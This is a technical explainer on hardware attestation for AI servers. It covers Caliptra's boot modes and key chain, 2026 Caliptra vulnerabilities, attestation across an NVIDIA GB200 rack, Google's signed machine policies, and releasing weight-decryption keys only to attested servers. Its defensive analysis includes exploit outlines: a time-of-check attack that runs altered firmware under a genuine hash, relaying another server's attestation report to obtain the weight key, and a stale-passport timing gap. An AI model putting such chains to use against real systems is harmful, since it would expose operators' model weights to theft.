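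Version 1 works only in what the specification calls passive mode, which version 2 still supports. An accelerator in passive mode typically boots as follows:

1. The power-on logic starts two boot ROMs, the accelerator's own and Caliptra's.
2. Caliptra's ROM derives its first keys and signals that it is ready.
3. The accelerator's ROM passes Caliptra its firmware. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures, measures the firmware and starts it.
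4. The accelerator's ROM measures the accelerator's first firmware, sends the hash to Caliptra and then runs that firmware.
5. Each later stage checks and measures the next one, and sends Caliptra the hash before running it.
6. Caliptra signs the collected measurements when a verifier asks for them.

The accelerator may also load some of its own firmware before Caliptra's. Until Caliptra's firmware loads, Caliptra's ROM can store up to eight measurements. If the accelerator sends more, it must switch off attestation until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

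In passive mode, Caliptra never reads the accelerator's firmware. It records the hashes it receives, and the accelerator decides whether to run the code. If a bug in the accelerator's boot ROM let an attacker run altered firmware and send Caliptra the genuine firmware's hash, Caliptra would sign that hash and a verifier would accept it. CHIPS Alliance includes manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip in its table of threats but lists no countermeasure. A buyer therefore has to trust the chip maker's boot ROM as well as Caliptra, and the maker may not have published that ROM's code.

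### Subsystem mode: Caliptra gives permission to run

In version 2's subsystem mode, Caliptra checks the rest of the chip's firmware itself. The design adds a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit, which runs the chip maker's own start-up code. The firmware arrives from outside, usually from the BMC:

1. Caliptra's ROM requests Caliptra's firmware. The BMC sends it, and the ROM checks, measures and starts it.
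2. The BMC sends a signed manifest with the expected hashes of the chip's other firmware. Caliptra checks the manifest's signature and measures it.
3. The BMC sends the control unit's firmware. Caliptra writes it into memory that the control unit cannot yet access, hashes it there and compares the hash with the manifest.
4. If the hashes match, Caliptra sets a "go" signal and the control unit starts.
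5. The control unit fetches the remaining firmware. Caliptra checks each piece against the manifest before setting that piece's own "go" signal.

The BMC delivers the firmware but cannot authorize it to run. If a compromised BMC changes one byte of the control unit's firmware, the hash no longer matches and the control unit doesn't start. Step 3 also closes the time-of-check gap, because Caliptra checks the same copy that the control unit later runs, in memory that nothing else can write to during the check.

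The chip maker has to build the equivalent protection for the remaining firmware. The specification requires Caliptra to authorise all code before it runs, but the maker designs the circuits that enforce this outside the Caliptra subsystem. Two accelerators with the same version of Caliptra could therefore differ in how well they block unapproved code.

### From a fused secret to a signing key

Caliptra's identity is a chain of DICE keys that starts from the unique device secret (UDS), which is stored in scrambled form in the chip's fuses. At a full restart, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the UDS, derives the first keys and erases the unscrambled secret. Even the ROM receives only a reference to a key, which lets it use the key without reading it.

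| Key | What it depends on | What signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID, the permanent identity | The device secret | The chip maker |
| LDevID, the owner's identity | The device secret and random data added by the owner | IDevID |
| First firmware alias key | LDevID's secret, Caliptra's first firmware stage and the debug state | LDevID |
| Runtime alias key | The previous stage's secret and Caliptra's main firmware | First firmware alias key |
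| Leaf keys | The runtime stage's secret and measurements of the rest of the chip | Runtime alias key |

Caliptra signs its response to a verifier with a leaf key, and the verifier checks the certificate chain from the chip maker down to that key.

Only the ROM can use the IDevID and LDevID keys, so an attacker who takes over Caliptra's main firmware can't use them to certify a false first stage. An operator can replace the main firmware while the chip runs but must restart the chip to replace the first stage, because the new first stage's certificate needs the LDevID key.

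### Random data from the owner

The maker sets IDevID at manufacture, and nobody can change it later. A dishonest factory worker who copied an accelerator's device secret before delivery could derive every key in the table and use any computer to sign reports that seem to come from a correctly booted accelerator.

Caliptra lets the cloud company add a secret that the worker has never seen. When the accelerator arrives, the company supplies a value, the chip mixes it with output from its own random number generator, and the result goes into fuses. The fuses have two 16-byte slots for this, and an owner can program each only once. After the next reset, the accelerator has a new LDevID, a key that the worker can't derive from the copied device secret alone. The cloud company records the LDevID and from then on accepts only reports that lead back to it.

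The first registration remains a weak point. IDevID signs the new LDevID's certificate, and the worker can use IDevID too, so a forged LDevID would carry a valid signature. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to use additional evidence, in a process that resists remote attempts to register a forged key. After registration, owners should reject any other LDevID that IDevID signs unless the device goes through registration again.

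This feature is optional for owners, and it doesn't help if someone extracts the fuse contents after the owner has programmed them, for example while the chip is away for repair. The LDevID certificate is valid until the end of 9999 and has no revocation service of its own, so the specification suggests that owners keep a list of accepted certificates or revoke a certificate further up the chain.

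A developer who rents the accelerator does not own that list. The developer can either trust the cloud company to identify the genuine LDevIDs, or rely on the chip maker's certificate and lose the protection against a stolen device secret.

### Two signers and two kinds of signature

The chip's maker (the "vendor" in the specification) and the chip's owner must both sign Caliptra's firmware. The ROM compares the vendor's keys with a hash in fuses, checks that nobody has revoked them, and verifies both signatures before it hashes the firmware. A vendor employee who signed malicious firmware would still need the owner's signature.

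This is a barrier only if the owner's key is also in the fuses, which is optional. Otherwise, the ROM takes the owner's public key from the firmware package it is checking, so anyone can act as the owner. Caliptra includes a hash of that key in the first firmware stage's certificate. A verifier that checks this hash against the expected value would detect someone else's key, but one that checks only the firmware's hash might not.

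The fuses also hold an anti-rollback counter. The ROM rejects firmware with a security version number below the counter, even if both signatures are valid. An operator that handles rollback elsewhere can permanently disable this check, and the setting appears in Caliptra's measurements.

Version 2 of Caliptra signs its certificates with two algorithms, ECDSA and ML-DSA. ECDSA is well established, but it relies on elliptic curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. ML-DSA is a newer standard that should resist such a computer but has been studied for less time. If the verifier checks both signatures, an attacker has to forge both. Firmware also carries two signatures, one using ECDSA and the other using either ML-DSA or an older quantum-resistant method, whichever the vendor chooses. An ML-DSA signature takes up 4,627 bytes in this design, compared with 96 for ECDSA. Using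 both algorithms now makes sense because a chip may stay in service for years and its permanent identity can't be replaced.

### Debug ports and updates in the record

Engineers need debug ports to find faults, but a port that exposes an accelerator's internal registers could also expose model weights. Caliptra therefore makes the debug state part of the chip's identity. When someone unlocks debugging on a production chip, Caliptra erases its keys and replaces the device secret with a publicly known test value. The chip can then no longer sign with its normal identity, and the certificate for its first firmware stage carries a debug flag. Returning to normal requires a full restart.

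The specification requires Caliptra to enter its own insecure state whenever the surrounding chip enters a debug state, and the chip maker again has to connect the two correctly. If an accelerator had a debug function that did not trigger the change, its reports would look normal while somebody read its memory.

Caliptra also records firmware changes made without a restart, which boot measurements alone would miss. It has one set of registers for the firmware running now and a second, cumulative set that covers every version run since the last full restart. Suppose two accelerators boot with firmware A. One updates to B and then to C, while the other updates directly to C. If B turns out to have a severe flaw, an attacker may have exploited it on the first accelerator before the update to C. The cumulative registers differ between the two accelerators, and a log of the updates lets the verifier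 identify which one ran B.

Firmware B could not have erased its own entry because the registers accept only additions. However, the verifier has to trust firmware C to report their contents accurately. Like boot measurements, the record also misses changes made only in memory.

This history complicates sealing. Caliptra doesn't seal secrets, but a TPM can seal one so that it opens only with a particular Caliptra leaf key. After a power cycle, the first accelerator's history is C instead of A, B and C, which gives it a different leaf key. If the owner had sealed a key for model weights to the old leaf key, the accelerator could no longer obtain the weights key. Caliptra can calculate the public key it will have after the restart, so the operator can reseal the secret to that key beforehand.

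### Attacks the design leaves to chip makers

The threat model assumes an attacker with full access to the chip's pins and connectors. It covers attempts to disturb the chip with voltage changes, heat or electromagnetic pulses, and attempts to infer keys from its power use. It excludes attacks that open the package or strip the silicon layer by layer.

CHIPS Alliance wants chip makers to shield the fuses that hold the device secret well enough that reading them destroys the chip, because a supply-chain attacker has practically unlimited time. An attacker who read the secret without damaging the chip could impersonate it later, whereas a buyer might notice a missing or replaced chip. The key that unscrambles the secret may be shared by a whole class of chips, but the specification lists a key unique to each chip as preferable. CHIPS Alliance expects a shared key to lose all its value within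 a number of quarters, since an attacker can take one chip apart without anyone noticing.

Manufacturing security is also out of scope. The chip maker has to generate the device secret, burn it into the fuses and get the right identity key to its certificate authority. CHIPS Alliance warns that, with version 1.0, someone in between could submit their own key and receive a genuine certificate for it. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the certificate request. The chip maker is also responsible for the foundry's work, physical countermeasures in the chip layout and certification. A customer therefore can't judge from Caliptra's published code how well a particular chip resists a laboratory attack.

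### NCC Group's review and the flaws of 2026

Microsoft hired NCC Group, the consultancy that had already reviewed the design of AWS's Nitro System, to examine Caliptra in August and September 2023. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers the ROM, the first firmware stage and the main firmware of version 0.9. Among other things, the reviewers looked for ways to bypass the firmware checks, drop measurements without trace or extract the device secret. They found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before the report came out.

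The review of version 0.9 shows that outsiders could find and report faults before chip makers had a finished version to build. But that version predates subsystem mode, which contains the most serious known flaws of 2026, and MacDonald and colleagues' AI agents were still finding bugs in Caliptra's main firmware years later.

At least five vulnerabilities in version 2 became public in 2026. The severity scores run from 0 to 10.

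| Flaw | Effect | Severity | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-11835 | Altered firmware runs under the original hash | 5.6, medium | ROM 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 |
| CVE-2026-5818 | An update can bypass the check on the control unit's firmware | 7.2, high | Firmware 2.0.0 to 2.0.1, and 2.1.0 |
| CVE-2026-7328 | A privileged local attacker can make the chip's services unavailable | 6.8, medium | Firmware 2.1.0 |
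| CVE-2026-6458 | Some changes to encrypted data go unnoticed | 5.1, medium | Firmware 2.0.0 to 2.0.1, and 2.1.0 |
| CVE-2026-11836 | Permission to debug one chip can unlock another | 1.8, low | ROM 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 and 2.1.0 to 2.1.1; firmware 2.0.0 to 2.0.1, and 2.1.0 |

CVE-2026-11835 matters most to a verifier, because the attestation looks correct. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a time-of-check gap in how Caliptra's ROM installs an update in subsystem mode. The attack would proceed as follows:

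1. The attacker already controls the control unit's firmware and starts an update of Caliptra's own firmware.
2. The attacker tells Caliptra where in memory the new firmware is. The ROM should accept only the area that the chip maker set aside for this, but it doesn't check the address.
3. The attacker has chosen memory that the control unit can write to. The ROM verifies a genuine firmware image there.
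4. The attacker changes the image before the ROM copies it into Caliptra's own memory.
5. Caliptra runs the altered firmware and continues to report the hash of the genuine one.

The altered code now runs inside the component that signs the chip's measurements. It would presumably have the genuine firmware's keys and could use them to sign false reports about the rest of the accelerator. The update history would not reliably reveal the altered code either, because a verifier trusts that history only if it trusts the firmware reporting it.

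The attack has demanding preconditions: compromised control-unit firmware, and memory that both the control unit and Caliptra can reach and that the chip maker has left unprotected. Passive mode is not affected. The Caliptra project assigned the medium score, and NVD had not added its own assessment by early August. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) indicates that the flaw was not on the list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. The score is still a poor guide for anyone who releases decryption keys based on an attestation, because the flaw defeats that evidence.

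CVE-2026-5818 might satisfy the first precondition. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, Caliptra's main firmware misreads the result of an internal function during an update without a restart, which lets an attacker with high privileges bypass the check on the control unit's new firmware. A chip with ROM 2.1.0 and firmware 2.1.0 would have both flaws, so an attacker might use this one to install malicious control-unit firmware and the other to take over Caliptra. Neither record describes this combination, which would still depend on unprotected memory.

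The other three flaws are less relevant to stolen weights. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* describes commands that accept unchecked memory addresses, which mainly threatens availability. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6458* credits Nvidia's offensive security team with finding an error in the integrity check that accompanies encrypted data. Exploiting the flaw in OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) requires access to the chip maker's service for signing debug permissions, and the flaw affects only chips that already share the same debug authority.

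### What an update can repair

Operators can fix flaws in Caliptra's firmware by installing a new version, but the published version information can be inconsistent. For CVE-2026-5818, OSV's data field lists 2.0.1 as the fixed version, while the description in the same entry says 2.0.1 is affected. Operators should follow the description and treat 2.0.1 as vulnerable.

CVE-2026-11835 is a flaw in Caliptra's ROM, which NCC Group describes as immutable mask ROM, meaning its contents are part of the manufactured silicon. A finished chip with ROM 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 will therefore keep the flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists ROM 2.1.2 as unaffected, so a chip maker can use that version in new chips.

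The owner of an affected chip can still make the attack harder. If the chip's access controls allow it, the chip maker may be able to release a firmware update that blocks the control unit's access to the memory in question. Fixing bugs in the control unit's firmware also removes ways to meet the attack's first precondition. A strict verifier could reject affected chips altogether if it has a record of which ROM each model contains.

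### Which chips contain Caliptra

In 2022, the newsletter SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips they bought for their data centres. Four years later, there is little public evidence that particular products use it.

Google wrote in September 2024 that Caliptra helps build trust in the firmware on chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", but it named no models. Its document describes an architecture, so it doesn't establish that any given TPU generation contains Caliptra. Bryankel claimed "broad adoption" in October 2025, also without naming a chip. In an analyst's note two months later, *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, Menting (2025) found that no vendor had announced an individual product line with Caliptra, but she expected adoption to accelerate in 2026.

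The companies that founded the Caliptra project don't necessarily use it in all their products. Menting notes that Nvidia has its own proprietary root of trust for each family of GPUs. Axiado, a maker of server control chips, says it has built Caliptra into its own chip and demonstrated it with servers based on AMD's Genoa and Turin processors. Caliptra is then on the same board as the AMD processor, but not inside it. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* says AMD's newer Venice processor has an enhanced root of trust and quantum-resistant algorithms. Those features would fit Caliptra 2, but the article's description of them doesn't mention it.

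None of these sources names a server processor or AI accelerator on sale that contains Caliptra. Such chips may well be in use, since cloud companies rarely publish the details of their custom hardware. But a developer can't assume that a rented GPU or TPU has Caliptra. The developer would have to ask the cloud company for the exact chip model, the Caliptra version and mode, and a certificate chain that the developer can check independently.

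Because few products are confirmed, it is also hard to tell how many chips CVE-2026-11835 affects. Few chips with the affected ROM are likely to be in service yet, because version 2.1 came out less than a year before the flaw became public and new processors usually take longer than that to go from finished design to data centre. Chipmakers that have not finished their designs can switch to 2.1.2.

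## Checking every device in an AI server before it receives work

A root of trust usually reports on one part of a server, such as a processor or a network card, but an AI server has dozens of parts with their own firmware. Whoever decides whether the server may load a model's weights therefore has to collect many signed reports and check them together.

### The computers in an NVIDIA GB200 rack

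NVIDIA's GB200 system is a rack of 72 GPUs that exchange data over fast links called NVLink. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a chapter of the manual for its own version of the rack, lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Each compute tray runs its own operating system and holds two Grace processors, four Blackwell GPUs, four ConnectX-7 network cards, five drives and two BlueField-3 cards, which are network cards with their own processor and BMC. A BMC and a second microcontroller, the Host Management Controller (HMC), manage the tray. Each switch tray holds two NVLink switch chips, with a processor and a BMC to run them.

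Some of these components have a root of trust inside them. Others have a separate security chip next to them, which NVIDIA calls an external root of trust. NVIDIA's *Simultaneously Updating the Firmware for Separate Rack Trays* includes an example firmware inventory for one compute tray and one switch tray, which shows where these separate chips are. It also lists FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits. Multiplying by the number of trays gives these totals for the rack:

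| Component | Number | Root of trust | Signed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace processors | 36 | Separate chip | 36 |
| Blackwell GPUs | 72 | Inside the GPU | 72 |
| ConnectX-7 network cards | 72 | Location not specified | 72 |
| BlueField-3 cards | 36 | One inside the card's main chip, and a separate chip for its BMC | 72 |
| Compute-tray BMCs and HMCs | 36 | Separate chip | 36 |
| Compute-tray FPGAs | 36 | Separate chip | 36 |
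| NVLink switch chips | 18 | Separate chip | 18 |
| Switch-tray processors | 9 | Separate chip, plus a TPM | 18 |
| Switch-tray BMCs and FPGAs | 18 | Separate chip | 18 |
| Total | 333 | | 378 |

The figure of 378 reports is an estimate. NVIDIA describes attestation in detail for the switch trays, and its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* confirms it for the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 cards. The estimate assumes that the separate chips in the compute trays sign reports as they do in the switch trays, and that the GB200's GPUs attest like other Blackwell GPUs. According to NVIDIA's post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a Blackwell GPU has a private signing key fused into it during manufacture, but the post doesn't name the GB200.

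The device count changes with each generation. NVIDIA says the GB300 rack has newer ConnectX-8 cards and only 18 BlueField-3 cards. In the later Vera Rubin generation, the NVLink switch chip supports SPDM attestation too.

### What the reports cover

According to NVIDIA's description of the switch tray, each separate security chip guards two flash memories that hold its component's firmware. The chip measures their contents and its own firmware. The tray's BMC collects these measurements over SPDM, and an outside verifier requests them from the BMC through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers.

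The switch tray also has a TPM, which measures the boot loaders of the tray's operating system and part of the boot firmware's settings. NVIDIA exposes these measurements only through the tray's operating system, so a verifier that contacts only the BMC doesn't receive them.

A verifier can also get the SPDM measurements through the operating system, where the nonce is optional. If the verifier leaves it out, the BMC generates one. The verifier then can't tell how recent the report is, because a compromised BMC could return an old report with its original nonce. An operator who wants fresh evidence should always supply the nonce.

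One GPU report can cover several computers. The NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* describes three microcontrollers in the older H100 GPU that are links in one chain of trust. Another thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explains that the GPU signs measurements of its boot firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the driver, which runs on the main processor. A verifier has to get the driver's measurement from there, for example as part of the operating system image. If the verifier checks only the GPU, an altered driver could copy the weights while every GPU report looks correct.

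NVIDIA supplies both the certificates for its devices and the expected measurements. This is convenient for an operator that writes its own verifier, but the operator then depends on NVIDIA for both sides of the comparison. On the switch tray, the separate security chips accept only certificates that lead back to NVIDIA, so an operator can't install its own certificates.

### Parts that have firmware but no listed root of trust

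The inventory also includes parts with no separate security chip. Each compute tray has five CPLDs, which are small programmable chips that typically control power and reset signals. Each switch tray has four, for a total of 126 in the rack. The rack also has about 99 drives. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists firmware for the rack's 48 power supplies and for the power shelf controllers.

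These parts may still have some protection. For example, a drive can contain a root of trust, and the management controllers in HPE servers use SPDM to authenticate drives attached directly to the processor. NVIDIA's inventory doesn't show whether the GB200's drives can attest.

An altered CPLD is a more worrying threat to model weights than an altered power supply or drive, because a chip that controls reset signals might interfere with the order in which a board checks and starts its components. An altered power supply could shut down a tray but has no obvious way to read the weights. An altered drive could return a changed file, but a program that checks the file's signature or hash would detect the change.

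### TPU and Trainium servers

Google and AWS have described their own accelerator servers in less detail in the documents covered so far. Google doesn't mention TPUs in its account of attestation, where the example machine has one root of trust for the main processor and another for a network card. It also doesn't specify in its other documents which TPU generations have Titan or Caliptra.

In its descriptions of Nitro, AWS doesn't say whether a Trainium chip has its own root of trust or can sign its measurements. A developer that wants to host model weights on TPUs or Trainium chips would have to ask the cloud company which devices attest and whether the developer's own verifier can read their attestation reports.

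### Google's signed policy for each machine

Google's method gives each machine its own attestation policy, a signed file that lists every root of trust the machine should contain. For each one, the policy gives:

- the root certificate that its signatures must lead back to
- its unique hardware identity
- the firmware version it should be running
- the expected measurement of each boot stage it reports on
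- its name and its physical location in the machine, which the repair systems use

When staff assemble or repair a machine, Google updates a hardware model that defines which roots of trust the machine should have. Google's fleet-management software combines this model with the list of software the machine should run. It then generates the policy, signs it and stores it on the machine.

Google checks the machine at several points, including just before it assigns work:

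1. The verifier, which can be the job scheduler, fetches the policy from the machine. It checks the signature and confirms that Google has not revoked the policy.
2. The verifier sends each root of trust a challenge with a nonce. The BMC passes on the challenges and returns the signed answers.
3. The verifier checks the signatures and certificates, and compares each hardware identity and firmware version with the policy.
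4. It compares the measurements of each boot stage with the policy.
5. If everything matches, the machine receives the job, the user data and short-lived credentials. If anything fails, it receives none of them, and the repair system gets an alert.

Google requires these credentials for any significant action that involves a networked service, so they add a second barrier on top of Titan's sealed machine credential. The verifier also challenges each root of trust directly, whereas in Microsoft's Cerberus design it would rely on one main chip to have checked the others.

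If a technician replaces a network card with another of the same model running the same genuine firmware, every measurement still matches. But the new card has a different hardware identity, so the machine fails the check until somebody records the repair and Google issues a new policy. This would catch a technician who secretly swapped in a card prepared for an attack, but it also takes a healthy machine out of service when somebody forgets to record a repair.

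Google describes challenging only the roots of trust named in the policy, so this check, like the one in Cerberus, would miss an extra device plugged into a spare slot.

### Revoking a policy without a live database

Signed policies are also vulnerable to rollback. Suppose policy 812 permits a version of network-card firmware that turns out to have a serious flaw, and Google replaces the policy with 813, which requires the patched version. An intruder who controls the machine could reinstall the old firmware and put policy 812 back on the disk. Google's signature on policy 812 would still be valid, and every measurement would match it.

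Each policy therefore has a unique revocation serial number. When Google changes what a machine should run, it revokes the old policy, and verifiers reject any policy on their revocation list. The intruder can't change the number in policy 812 without invalidating the signature. Deleting the policy doesn't help either, because the verifier then has nothing to approve.

If the verifier looked up the current policy in a central database each time, the scheduler couldn't assign any work, even to healthy machines, whenever that database was unreachable. In the conference talk *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale*, Google engineers Andersen and Jonathan (2021) name high availability as one of the main design constraints, along with fleet size and the growing complexity of the machines.

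Google therefore makes everything the verifier needs available without a call to another service. The policy is on the machine being tested. The public keys for checking policies come with the operating system on the verifier's own machine, and Google distributes revocation lists in the background.

The disadvantage is that a verifier will accept a revoked policy until it receives the new list. Google can send a list urgently during an incident, but it doesn't say how long the list takes to reach every verifier. A live query would shorten this delay at the risk of stopping all scheduling. Google's choice seems reasonable for a company that starts jobs constantly.

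### When healthy machines fail

A check on hundreds of devices will sometimes reject a machine that nobody has tampered with. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 machines with 30 attesting devices each, one round of checks covers 300,000 devices. If a healthy device wrongly fails 0.01% of the time, the round produces about 30 false failures, nearly all on different machines. That would take about 30 machines out of service, and if each has four GPUs, as a GB200 compute tray does, about 120 GPUs would sit idle.

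More generally, if each of n devices wrongly fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole machine fails is:

`1 - (1 - p)^n`

The result depends heavily on how many devices have to pass together. A model spread over all 72 GPUs of a GB200 rack might need all 378 reports to be correct:

| False failures per device | Machine with 30 devices | Rack with 378 reports |
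|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 31% |

At a rate that rejects one machine in 333, about one rack in 27 would fail.

If the cause is temporary, such as a lost message, the verifier can repeat the request. This doesn't weaken the check, because a device with altered firmware still can't give the right answer the second time. With one retry, the expected number of false failures in the imaginary fleet falls from 30 to 0.003.

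Retries don't help when the expected value is wrong. Google says most of its attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts, which can affect many machines at once. If new network-card firmware reached 2,000 machines before their policies listed it, all 2,000 would fail attestation, however often the verifier retried. Google therefore automatically stops a rollout and alerts its engineers when attestation failures rise.

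Even a normal update can cause a mismatch. NVIDIA publishes one set of reference measurements for both switch chips in a tray, because they should run the same firmware. During an update, one chip may briefly run the new version while the other still has the old one. A verifier that accepts only one version would then reject the tray.

Such failures put pressure on operators to loosen the policy. They can see the cost of 120 idle GPUs every day, whereas a real attack may never happen. If one machine in the imaginary fleet did have altered firmware, the staff would see 31 failures, 30 of them false, and might come to treat every failure as a nuisance. They could then loosen the policy in several ways:

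- They could accept the old and new firmware versions together. This prevents failures during a rollout, but an intruder can reinstall the old version until somebody removes it from the list.
- They could stop requiring a report from a device that often fails to answer. Altered firmware on that device could then avoid detection by staying silent.
- They could record failures but let the machine work anyway. The machine may then have received the weights before anyone reads the log.

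A narrow exception with an expiry date does less damage than a permanent one. An operator could also apply strict rules only to machines that will receive valuable weights and let less sensitive work run on the rest.

When a machine fails the check, Google keeps it out of service while automation tries to reimage it, or reinstall its software. If that doesn't work, Google reverses the rollout or releases a fix. Reimaging may leave altered firmware in place, but the machine would then fail the next check too. The larger risk is that reimaging destroys evidence of a break-in. Microsoft requires Azure staff to investigate a host before repairing it, which preserves more evidence but takes more work for each false failure.

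### Common rules for devices from different makers

An operator can more easily write a policy for 30 devices if they all respond to the same requests in the same way. The Open Compute Project sets requirements for both the devices and the server that checks them. Each device must have an unchangeable hardware root of trust and a unique identity, and run only signed firmware. It must also sign its response to a challenge, which is optional in SPDM. The server, or a trusted service acting for it, must find out which devices are present and check their certificates and signatures.

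The goal is an inventory of every security-relevant device, including those that can't attest. It could reveal an extra device in a spare slot, which a list of expected roots of trust would miss.

Under the requirements, a device should also be able to report its capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power, even while the server holds its PCIe connection in reset. The server can then check a network card before the card can read host memory. If a device can't report this early, the server can start everything normally and stay out of production until the checks pass. This is easier to build, but a malicious card can attack the host before being checked.

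Measurements must include everything that affects the device's security and, to reduce false failures, leave out settings that change often and don't affect security. If somebody has enabled a debug port that could compromise the device, the verifier must be able to detect this, either directly or through a changed measurement. A device must also notify the server after it resets, and the server must then repeat the whole attestation.

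However, the Open Compute Project lets each operator decide what to accept. The operator chooses whether to admit devices that can't attest, what to do about certificates that expired while a device was in a warehouse, and whether an error should stop the process or only be logged. An operator may even accept whatever a device first reports and require later reports to match, which would approve a card altered before delivery. Two servers with compliant devices could therefore handle altered firmware differently, with one rejecting it and the other only logging it.

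Adoption is also uneven. The Open Compute Project's 2023 requirements call for SPDM 1.2 or higher and a command that installs a certificate on the device. NVIDIA says attestation on its network devices follows the project's guidelines, but its documents, updated in March 2026, describe SPDM 1.1. The security chips on the GB200's switch tray don't accept an operator's own certificates.

OpenPRoT, short for Open Platform Root of Trust, aims to standardise the firmware inside the security chips on a server board. The project says companies often design these chips for a particular server, with custom interfaces, which makes it slow and expensive for customers to change suppliers. It is writing a specification for the Open Compute Project and open firmware that different chips can run. The firmware would start the server's components securely, manage their updates and collect their attestation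 reports.

If the collecting chip's firmware forwards each device's own signed report, the verifier can check the devices itself, and the chip needs no more trust than the BMC in Google's method. If the chip sends only a summary, a flaw in its firmware could hide an altered GPU.

The specification is a work in progress, at version 0.5, and requires SPDM 1.3 or later, so a board that followed it would need another way to query the SPDM 1.1 devices in a GB200 rack.

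## Releasing weight decryption keys only to attested servers

When a cloud company tests its machines before giving them work, it alone decides which ones may hold a model's weights. The model's owner can add its own condition by encrypting the weights and keeping the decryption key in a key service, which stores keys and controls who may use them. If the service gives the key only to servers that pass attestation, any other server can download the files but can't decrypt them.

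### From encrypted files to a loaded model

Owners commonly use two keys. The weight key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which stays in the key service, encrypts the weight key:

`encrypted weights = Enc(weight key, weights)`

`wrapped key = Enc(wrapping key, weight key)`

The owner can store the wrapped key next to the weights, because only the key service can decrypt it. Replacing the wrapping key then means re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of a terabyte. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are large enough to exceed the limits on how much data one key can safely encrypt. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, also handles at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so a one-terabyte model must be encrypted in at least 15 pieces.

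In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, a server gets the weight key roughly as follows:

1. The server downloads the encrypted weights and the wrapped key.
2. A program in an isolated part of the server creates a new key pair for this exchange and keeps the private key in its own memory.
3. The program obtains a signed attestation report that contains its measurements and the new public key.
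4. It sends the report and the wrapped key to the key service over an encrypted connection.
5. A verifier, which may be part of the key service, checks the report against the attestation policy.
6. If the report passes, the key service unwraps the weight key, encrypts it with the public key from the report and returns the result.
7. The program decrypts the weight key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and loads them into the accelerators.

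The weight key can't be built into the program. The program's image is unencrypted until it runs, so anyone with a copy could read the key, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

AWS's key service, KMS, performs steps 5 and 6. An instance attaches its attestation document to a decryption request, and KMS compares the registers in the document with the values in the key's policy. AWS's sample policy requires particular values in registers 4 and 12, which cover the boot program and its command line. It also requires the instance to have a role that the customer assigned.

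The customer has to add this condition to the key's policy. If a customer creates a key without writing a policy, AWS supplies one that gives the customer's account full access to the key, including decryption, without requiring attestation. An intruder with sufficient rights in that account could then decrypt the weight key from any computer.

### Tying the report to the receiving key

Suppose server A runs the approved program and an attacker controls server B. If the report contains no public key, B can send the key service A's report with B's public key. A's report is genuine, so it passes in step 5. In step 6 the key service encrypts the weight key for B, and in step 7 B decrypts the weights, although nobody has checked what B is running. A nonce doesn't prevent this if B can forward the challenge to A.

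The attack fails if the signed report contains the public key. If B replaces the key, the signature no longer matches. If B leaves the report alone, it receives a reply that only A can decrypt.

The encrypted connection in step 4 keeps outsiders from reading the messages, but on its own it doesn't show that the machine at the other end is the one described in the attestation report. ANSSI recommends open protocols such as RA-TLS, which tie the connection to the attestation evidence.

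The protection also depends on who can choose the public key. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes a command that takes the key as an input. An intruder who could run this command on server A might obtain a genuine report containing B's public key, and B could then decrypt the reply. The owner therefore has to build an image in which only the loading program can request reports. AWS suggests an image that nobody can log in to, which would remove the easiest way for an intruder to run the command.

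### When an approval outlives the server's state

A genuine attestation report with the right key can still describe a server that has since changed. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* partly addresses this for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the hypervisor. The verifier issues a new nonce for each key release and rejects old evidence.

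AWS's key service doesn't use a nonce. An outsider who resubmits a recorded document gains nothing, because only the matching private key can decrypt the reply. But an intruder who steals that private key could reuse the document for as long as the key service accepts it. AWS's certificates for Nitro Enclaves expire after three hours, which should limit such reuse. A program can reduce the risk further by erasing the private key once it has the weight key.

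In some systems, one service verifies the server's evidence and another releases the key. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes two arrangements. In the passport model, the verifier gives the server a signed result, which the server presents to the key service. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the key service, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model lets the key service work without contacting the verifier, but the server may change between receiving the result and presenting it.

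Suppose a server receives a one-hour passport at 9:00, reboots into altered firmware at 9:10 and presents the passport at 9:20. If the passport isn't tied to a key, the altered server receives the weight key in step 6. If it is tied to a private key that existed only in memory, the reboot has erased that private key and the server can't complete step 7. But if an intruder alters the running program at 9:10 without a reboot, the private key stays in memory and the intruder gets the weights. A background check at 9:20 wouldn't detect this change either, because the boot measurements would still match.

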